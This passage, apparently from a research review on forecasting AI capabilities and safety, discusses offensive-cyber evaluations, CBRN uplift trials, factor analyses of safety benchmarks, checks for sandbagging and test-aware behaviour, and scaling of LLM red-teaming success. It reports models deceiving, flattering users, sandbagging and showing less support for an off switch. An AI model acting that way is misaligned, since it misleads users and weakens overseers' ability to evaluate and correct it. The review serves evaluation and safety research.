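On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the high forecast and within the method's usual error. The Cybench forecast appears to have soon become too low. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker must find a hidden piece of text. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reported in 2026 that such exercises may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

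RE-Bench is harder to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, but those results come from later models and different tasks.

### The ECI and METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, here for a 50% success rate, is a natural target for a capability index because it is expensive to measure. Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models with a known horizon, fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from capability, and tested it on the other 40%. Their index explained 85% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%,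 but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a known horizon. SWE-bench Verified predicted less accurately than simply guessing the average horizon, even though METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

On their scale, the fitted line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, gets about 181 minutes. METR's own estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

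An index that explains 85% of the variance still leaves sizable errors, because horizons vary widely. If models' horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of 10, predictions from the index will typically be off by a factor of about 2.4. Ho and colleagues' ten most capable models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to roughly a factor of two in horizon. The index therefore easily separates 2023 models from 2025 models, but the differences between leading models are no bigger than its likely errors. The random split also made the test easier than real forecasting, because the data included models both older and newer than the hidden ones.

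The trend in the index forecast the trend in horizons reasonably well. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that capability was growing fast enough to double horizons about every five months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

People disagree more about what the horizon means for real work. An index can forecast METR's test well and still overstate what models do outside it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the ECI estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real assignments are often vague and can't be checked automatically, whereas METR's tasks usually have a clear goal and a way to score the answer. *How good are Fable 5.2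 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar gap at Epoch AI, where none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on its own work tasks.

### A jump in hacking ability

AISI provided a stricter test in December 2026, with a clearly dangerous skill. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network so far, imitates a well-defended company. AISI planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier networks, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No defenders were responding to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

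*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, so a good forecast would have saved mostly building time, and AISI could have started on a harder network sooner. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

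The two models' scores on the general indices differed too little to predict a change this large. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. With the slope of 0.22 from the earlier example, a 4-point gain would raise a 10% success rate to about 21%. A model with that success rate would almost never succeed 11 times in a row. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its Intelligence Index and scored GPT-6 Astra only 2 points higher on its index of coding agents.

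Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 10%, the curve would need a slope of about 0.84 per index point to connect the two models, nearly four times the slope in the example.

The difference was much clearer in tests of hacking skill. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, ran both models on FrontierCyber, which tests whether they can find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether they can carry out a whole attack. The success rates come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last column gives the slope needed for the 4-point ECI difference to explain each rise.

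| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Slope per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 0.59 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.22 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 0.28 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 0.34 |

These slopes are rough because the true difference between the models could be several points larger or smaller than 4. Still, success on CyScenarioBench more than doubled between two models that the general indices placed close together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had also found that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had trouble with hardened targets and lost coherence on long tasks. Zero Energy is a hardened target that takes many hours to break into.

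When an attack has many steps, gradual improvement at each step can also produce a sudden rise in how often a model completes the attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and every one must succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it will complete the attack 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the numbers would differ in practice, but the rise tends to be steeper for attacks with more steps.

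One reason to measure partial progress is that it can show improvement before any model completes the task. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A forecaster who recorded only complete break-ins might have seen only failures for much of that period. If every model so far has failed, the data can't show the capability score at which the success rate will start to rise. A curve with a midpoint just above the best model's score fits the failures as well as one with a midpoint 30 points higher.

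The ECI did better on an earlier and easier set of tests. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* (gentic news) reports that on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Their ECI scores follow the same order, at 158.7, 156.5 and 155.9. This is only weak support, because there are just three models and their ECI intervals overlap. The same article reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's earlier network with weaker defenses, in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. These intermediate success rates are useful for forecasting because they show that the models have reached the rising part of the curve.

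Specialized tests eventually become too easy, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so the benchmark can't measure further improvement. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. RAND recommends new tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and acknowledges they will be much more complex and expensive.

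AISI plans to test other companies' leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 has an index of 164, halfway between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Using the steep slope of 0.84, and again assuming a 10% success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the forecast success rate for Fable 5.1 on Zero Energy is a little under 40%. A model that failed or succeeded every time would suggest that something other than general capability determines the result.

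### When developers train for or against a skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

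If removing the material left the model's other skills intact, its score on a general index would not change, and a curve fitted to models with ordinary training data would predict about 90.5%, which is 9.5 points too high. This error is slightly larger than the typical error of Pimpale and colleagues' best method, and it would recur in every model trained this way instead of averaging out.

The filter undid only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor's 33%. Hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning, so a model can probably work out much of what it hasn't read. General capability would therefore have predicted most of the improvement but missed the effect of the filter. This result comes from one model and one test, and a filter might remove more of a skill that depends on specialized facts.

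A capability index can also underestimate how well a specialized model will do on a particular test. In Epoch AI's data, the general model Falcon-180B and the much smaller programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have almost the same index (114.0 and 113.6). But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Falcon scored 54% and Qwen scored 84%. Similarly, a model trained heavily on attacks could do better on dangerous-capability tests than its index would predict.

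A forecaster can reduce these errors by including a few inexpensive tests of the dangerous skill itself and by asking how the developer chose the training data. If a model's score on the skill tests differs greatly from the score predicted from the general index, the forecaster has reason to look more closely.

### Biology questions and human uplift

In the cyber tests, the proxy and the target both measure what a model can do by itself. The result of an uplift trial also depends on the people using the model and what they could do without it, so the model's accuracy on biology questions only partly determines that result.

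That may be why the $1.9 million laboratory trial found no clear benefit from models with high benchmark scores, while the study of novices working at a computer found a large one. Computer tasks resemble benchmark questions more closely than work with pipettes and cell cultures does.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an Amazon study that compared the quality of a model's instructions with the model's effect on people's plans. Participants had some scientific training but no degree in the relevant field, and they wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with internet search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group used only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. Experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness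 and chance of success without knowing which group had written it.

By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared in all the fields, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. Good instructions therefore poorly predicted which fields would show uplift, although the trial may have missed real effects in the other fields. The group that revised its plans had an extra day, and no group spent a second day revising without the model, so the additional time could explain some of any improvement from revision.

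The same paper reviews an earlier RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, all with internet access and some with a language model as well. The experiment found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and an experiment with 15 teams could detect only a large effect, so the result is of little help in forecasting today's models.

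One explanation for the gap between benchmarks and trials is that novices can already find some of the answers online. If a novice can find a correct protocol with a search engine, a model that gives the same protocol adds little, however high its benchmark score. Another is that benchmark questions describe the problem clearly, while a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a mistake that an expert would immediately describe to the model.

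The need for manual skill can also make a model's benefit hard to detect. For example, a model might raise the chance of success from 80% to 90% on each of nine steps in a procedure but not help with the tenth, a delicate manipulation that novices manage 10% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps would then rise from 1.3% to 3.9%. With about 77 people in each group, as in the laboratory trial, roughly one person would be expected to succeed without the model and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The trial's results fit this pattern, since people with AI access got further on nearly all the intermediate steps.

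Biology benchmarks may still be useful for forecasting uplift, despite these results. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to help anyone carry it out, so a low score is more informative than a high one, provided the model didn't deliberately underperform. But researchers haven't yet put models of different strengths through the same uplift trial, as METR does with its tasks. The published trials used different tasks, participants and measures of success, so nobody can fit a single curve to their results. Adding weaker and stronger models to a future laboratory trial would be a comparatively cheap way to find out whether benchmark scores predict uplift at all.

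## Whether safety benchmarks measure one trait or several

Many target evaluations depend on propensity as well as capability. If safe behavior were a single trait, a developer could use one short test to forecast a model's scores on every other safety test. If it were several traits, a model could do well on the short test and still behave badly in other ways. Two research groups investigated this with factor methods in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

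### One component across 37 behaviors

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including honesty, protecting private data and accepting human control. Many scenarios put more pressure on the model as the conversation goes on. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that spends $150 to win a customer who will pay only $60. If the model points out the problem, the user replies that Uber lost money for years too. If the model still objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. A model does well if it sticks to its assessment. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (exemplary).

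A principal component analysis of the scores found one dominant component, which explained 60.2% of the variance. The second explained 7.8%. Only the first passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a cutoff of 5.34. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, so a model that resisted flattery usually also protected private data and refused to manipulate users. Petrova and Burden compare the dominant component to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

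The component represents some behaviors much better than others, as their loadings show.

| Behavior | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 0.885 | 78% |
| Protecting sensitive data | 0.809 | 65% |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 0.493 | 24% |
| Accepting valid corrections | 0.468 | 22% |
| Not sandbagging | 0.232 | 5% |
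| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators could test a few well-chosen behaviors as proxies for the rest. Multiplying two behaviors' loadings gives the correlation that the component implies, which roughly indicates where this could work. The implied correlation is 0.85 for strategic deception and sycophancy, so testing one would reduce the typical error in forecasting the other by almost half. It is only 0.47 for strategic deception and prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, so the error would fall by about 12%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 4.66, but scored 3.36 against prefill attacks. These figures describe the 24 models in the sample, and Petrova and Burden didn't withhold any behaviors and try to predict them.

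Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Its low loading doesn't show that it is a separate trait, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Either way, a model's general score barely helps predict whether it will sandbag.

The negative loading for self-preservation is harder to interpret, because Petrova and Burden's explanation conflicts with their scoring guide. They write that models with high general scores show less self-preservation. But in the guide's example, a user asks the model whether it would like its developers to remove its off switch. A model that supports keeping the switch gets a 5, and one that argues against keeping it gets a 1. If the judge scored every self-preservation scenario this way, a negative loading means models with high general scores were slightly less supportive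 of human control.

The loading is too small to support either reading. With 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.49 to 0.30. Safety researchers can therefore learn very little from the general score about how a model will respond to being shut down, which is one of the behaviors they most want to predict.

### Three factors across eight benchmarks

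Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight existing safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.

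The researchers used the two-parameter model from item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, counting a safe, truthful or suitably helpful response as correct. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every question. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit where values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%.

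Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so either could replace the other. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors were almost uncorrelated, at 0.01.

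Averaging these benchmarks can therefore produce a misleading safety score. A model that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would get the same average. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes all three scores rise with refusals, but the average then measures strictness, and the model that refuses everything gets the highest score.

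The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the other two. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When the researchers analyzed individual questions instead of benchmark scores, adding a second dimension improved predictions for withheld models more than twice as much as adding a third. They consider at least two dimensions well established.

The scoring method may also have influenced the third factor, which consists of AdvBench (another set of harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (which concerns health). These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, in which a program searches answers for particular phrases. Models that phrase refusals unusually could do badly on both, regardless of how they actually behave. The factors' names are also an unreliable guide to their content, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but grouped with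 TruthfulQA.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests reward. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors is about answering harmless requests. Their judge considers caution and helpfulness together, since a score of 5 requires the model to keep appropriate limits while remaining helpful. Good judgment would therefore raise a model's scores on all the behaviors, and refusing everything would lower them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score refusal and over-refusal on separate benchmarks, so the conflict between them appears as a negative correlation.

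Each near-duplicate test also makes the first component larger. Petrova and Burden, for example, score deception, strategic deception and resistance to deception as separate behaviors, and the first two correlate at 0.93. Even benchmarks with the same stated purpose can cover different topics. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five safety datasets into six topics and found that one dataset concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm.

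The two groups also used different formats. The eight benchmarks record one answer to one prompt, while the 904 scenarios are long conversations. In these, a model has to notice, for example, that a series of innocent-looking questions about passwords is leading toward breaking into someone's account. That takes a general skill that would help a model in many of the scenarios.

Using the same judge to score two behaviors can create a correlation between the scores. Suppose the behaviors are unrelated, but the judge gives some models higher scores on both because of their writing style. If the variance of this style bonus is half the variance of the true scores, the recorded scores will correlate at 0.33.

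Petrova and Burden compared their judge with human raters and with other AI judges. On 50 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the human raters' average scores. Judges from OpenAI and Google largely agreed with it about which responses were better, and they favored Claude models by about the same margin, which is evidence against company bias. But the judge and the human raters seldom agreed on which faults a model had committed. A more direct check would be to have different judges score different behaviors and see whether the large component remains.

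With only 24 models, Petrova and Burden could also have missed smaller factors. Random data with 24 rows and 37 columns often produce a first eigenvalue above 5. A separate factor made up of three perfectly correlated behaviors would have an eigenvalue of only about 3, too small to distinguish from chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 models and eight benchmarks, so they could detect smaller factors.

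Finally, the correlations may come from developers training many behaviors at once, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. A company that invests heavily in safety training will probably improve honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together. The five highest-scoring models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three lowest came from Mistral. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they can't tell whether the correlations reflect an underlying trait or similar training.

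If shared training produces the correlations, the general score may forecast differences between companies' models well but help little when a developer compares ten checkpoints of one model.

### Refusals in ten languages

Refusal looks like a single trait when researchers study it alone. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations from five model families on harmful requests in ten languages. The requests covered 18 kinds of harm, with ten responses collected for each request. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, which suggests that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request will usually refuse the others.

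This agrees with the strong refusal factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, and it doesn't contradict their other factors, since Zhang and colleagues measured neither truthfulness nor over-refusal. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations is also less broad than it might seem, because most were the same 16 models run with different amounts of randomness, and one AI judge scored all the responses. On a second dataset, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues fell to 3.31, barely above their cutoff of 3.

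Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their statistical model could forecast individual responses. It reached an AUROC of 0.94, or 0.875 when they withheld all responses in one language. Results from part of a refusal test can therefore predict much of the rest, including results in an untested language.

The language still matters. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, even though developers often worry that safety training works less well in other languages. Across the configurations of xAI's Grok models, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, so a developer who tested Grok only in Bengali would have seriously underestimated its failure rate in English.

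### How closely safety scores follow capability

If safety scores mostly reflected general capability, a forecaster could use a capability index and skip the safety tests. Petrova and Burden compared their general component with the ECI for 19 of their models and found a correlation of 0.72. Capability explains about 52% of the variance in the component, so knowing a model's ECI would reduce the typical error in forecasting its score on the component by about 31%. With so few models, the true correlation could be between about 0.39 and 0.88.

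The earlier paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that the relation between capability and safety scores depends heavily on the safety benchmark. It calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared these scores with the models' results on many safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

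| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social bias | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

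Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company can therefore train a larger model, get a better score on such a benchmark and present it as progress in safety, which they called "safetywashing". They noticed that tests of moral knowledge tended to follow capability while tests of behavior did not, but warned against assuming this pattern without measuring it.

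A strong negative correlation is as useful for forecasting as a strong positive one. In 2024, a model's capability score predicted its knowledge of hazardous biology well and its sycophancy moderately well, but was much less useful for predicting its resistance to jailbreaks.

These correlations can change with training methods. Among 2024 chat models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic. In Petrova and Burden's newer sample, resisting sycophancy loaded 0.885 on a component that rises with capability, so the more capable models were probably less sycophantic. Developers may have trained against sycophancy in the meantime, or the two tests may measure different things. Either way, a forecaster who applied the 2024 correlation to the newer models would have got the direction wrong.

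If TruthfulQA scores still correlate with capability, the truthfulness factor in the three-factor finding may partly be a capability factor, which would help explain why it is unrelated to refusal strictness. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used written answers.

Recent models with almost equal capability scores can still behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%.

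GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had equal scores on the Intelligence Index in September 2026. But with both models at their highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. A forecaster who had only the index would have expected equal rates.

Newer versions of the index and the knowledge test show a similar gap between companies. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 66% of the questions right and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, so it got about 18% wrong, which puts its hallucination rate at roughly 50%.

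Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but scored only 50 on the index. Avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a 40-point difference in hallucination rate changes the index by only about 2 points. How often a model guesses depends largely on how its developer trained it, so a forecaster has to measure guessing directly.

### Shortening a safety test

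Measuring several traits separately costs more than measuring one, unless the tests can be short. Many benchmark questions are nearly useless for comparing models because almost every model passes them or almost every model fails them. Item response theory gives the amount of information in a question as

I = *a*²P(1 − P),

where *a* is the question's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. A question with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for a model with a 50% chance of passing. For a model with a 95% chance, the value is 0.19, so the evaluator would need about five such questions to learn as much. If the discrimination is 0.5, the value is only 0.06 even at a 50% chance.

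Information from different questions adds up, and the error in the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Ten questions with an information value of 1 each give an error of about 0.32, while ten with a value of 0.19 each give an error of about 0.73. On this scale, models typically differ from the average by 1.

An adaptive test uses this formula to choose questions for each model. The program first assumes that the model has average ability and asks the question that gives the most information at that level. Each time the model refuses a harmful request, the program raises its estimate and chooses a request that fewer models refuse. Each time the model complies, the program lowers its estimate and chooses an easier request.

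Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the questions using three quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest, over 20 random splits. About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. This cut the cost by 97–99%, and the short tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

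Most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions. For these three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The researchers also built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three factors. The table compares these tests with 25 random questions, giving the typical error on a score from 0 to 1 and the correlation with the full ranking.

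| Factor | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions | Ranking, chosen | Ranking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Careful selection helped most with ranking models on truthfulness and hardly helped with ranking them on contextual harm. An error of 0.047 is small compared with the differences across 192 varied models, but it is too large to distinguish two checkpoints whose true scores are 0.80 and 0.82.

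Choosing the best questions also risks overfitting. With fewer than 200 models, some questions appear to separate strong models from weak ones only by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions using one half, and tested them on the other. The questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. After the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values, the questions kept 68%.

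Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a short test that reproduces a benchmark forecasts safety only as well as the benchmark does. For example, if HarmBench scores don't predict how often a model helps criminals in ordinary use, ten questions that predict those scores won't either. The researchers add that the chosen questions may not stay informative for future models.

Shortening the test also removes questions that might reveal an unusual failure. The researchers discarded every question on which all the models got the same result, because such questions can't distinguish between them. If all 192 models refuse to explain how to poison a water supply, the short test omits that question, and a new model that would explain it could still get an excellent score.

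### Checking whether a model is behaving normally

A proxy is also misleading if the model behaves differently during the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to look for such changes. They told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. The researchers call this sandbagging, although the models were acting safer than usual, not less capable.

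The first check, known as person-fit, looks for improbable patterns of answers. Suppose a model's estimated ability gives it a 95% chance of refusing an obviously harmful request and a 5% chance of refusing a well-disguised one. It would refuse only the obvious request about 90% of the time, and only the disguised one about 0.25% of the time. Both patterns give the same total score of one refusal in two requests. But the second is about 360 times less likely, which suggests that something other than the model's usual tendency is affecting its answers.

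The researchers set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of normal models. It caught 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious about everything, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one.

Comparing a model with its own past results works better in that case. The researchers re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and compared it with an earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all three kinds. Each kind had only about 30 runs, so the percentages are approximate.

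False alarms would be a problem if sandbagging were rare. If five of 100 models sandbagged selectively, person-fit would catch about five and wrongly flag nine or ten others, so only about a third of the flagged models would be sandbagging. A flag therefore justifies testing a model again but doesn't prove that it is sandbagging.

The experiment was also easier than the cases that matter most, because prompts caused the unusual behavior. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to evade detection could vary its answers more cleverly. Comparing a model with its past results requires an estimate made when it was behaving normally. A new model has none, and if a model has been extra cautious in every test since its release, its past results will look just like its present ones.

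The same data can show whether an online model has changed since an earlier test. After two months, one model's answers scored differently on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation, even though its name had stayed the same. If a developer runs the cheap test before such a change and the red team starts after it, the forecast applies to a different version of the model from the one the red team tests.

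## Forecasting red-teaming success and rare failures

A safety benchmark sends every model the same requests, but red-teamers keep changing a request until it works, so their success depends on their skill as well as on the model. A widely used model also answers billions of queries, including many that no tester thought of. Researchers have tried to forecast how often an attacker of known ability will succeed and how dangerous the worst query among a very large number will be.

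### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as the attackers, so they could measure attacker and target on one scale. The scale was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If the attacker scores *A* and the target scores *T*, the capability gap is

gap = logit(*A*) − logit(*T*).

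The gap is zero when the two are equally capable and negative when the target is stronger. For each target, the researchers fitted the line

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*.

The slope *k* determines how quickly the success rate changes with the gap, and *b* determines the success rate when the attacker and target have equal scores. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and *b* is 1. An attacker that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro would then succeed 73% of the time against a target that also scores 50%, 43% of the time against one that scores 70%, and 9% of the time against one that scores 90%.

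The data covered more than 600 attacker-target pairs, from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The researchers first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and one successful attempt counted as success on that request. The researchers tried several automated methods on each pair and kept the result of the most successful one.

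The line fitted to each target's results explained, on average, about 64% of the variance in the logit of attack success. Attackers' success rose almost in proportion to their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering questions, possibly because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

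The targets differed greatly, even at similar sizes. The table shows five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The success rates are calculated from each target's *b*, and the last column shows how much of the variance in success rates the line explains.

| Target | *k* | *b* | Success rate of an equally capable attacker | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.18 | −4.15 | 2% | 16% |
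| Llama-3-8B | 1.23 | −1.78 | 14% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45 | −0.43 | 39% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.39 | 0.48 | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.15 | 2.80 | 94% | 80% |

Panfilov and colleagues attribute much of this spread to safety training. Llama 2 models refuse so strictly that they sometimes reject harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models lost most of this extra resistance. A forecaster who knows only the capability gap could therefore expect a success rate anywhere from near zero to near 100%. A few test attacks on the new target would help estimate its *b*.

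The relation carried over to some new models. A curve fitted to the Qwen family closely matched attack success against leading closed models from Google and OpenAI, which the researchers had not used to fit it. But all those targets were stronger than every attacker, so the test covered only the lower part of the curve. Lines fitted directly to four of the closed reasoning models explained only 29% to 47% of the variance in success rates.

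### Will human red-teamers stop succeeding?

Panfilov and colleagues extended the relation to people by treating a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. As models pass that score, the gap turns negative and the forecast success rate falls.

How far the success rate falls depends heavily on which line the forecaster uses. The published forecast has a slope of 1.73 and a *b* of −0.79, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. The lines listed for individual targets, excluding the same four early Llama models, have a median slope of 1.45 and a median *b* of 1.23, which give about 53%.

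The scale also becomes unreliable near the top. On the published line, raising the target's score from 95% to 98% cuts the forecast from 11% to 2%. If 2% of the benchmark's answer keys were wrong, two models with the same ability could differ by that much. There is little reason to think that a person's skill at persuading or misleading a model stays fixed at their exam score, since people learn from earlier attacks and can use AI tools.

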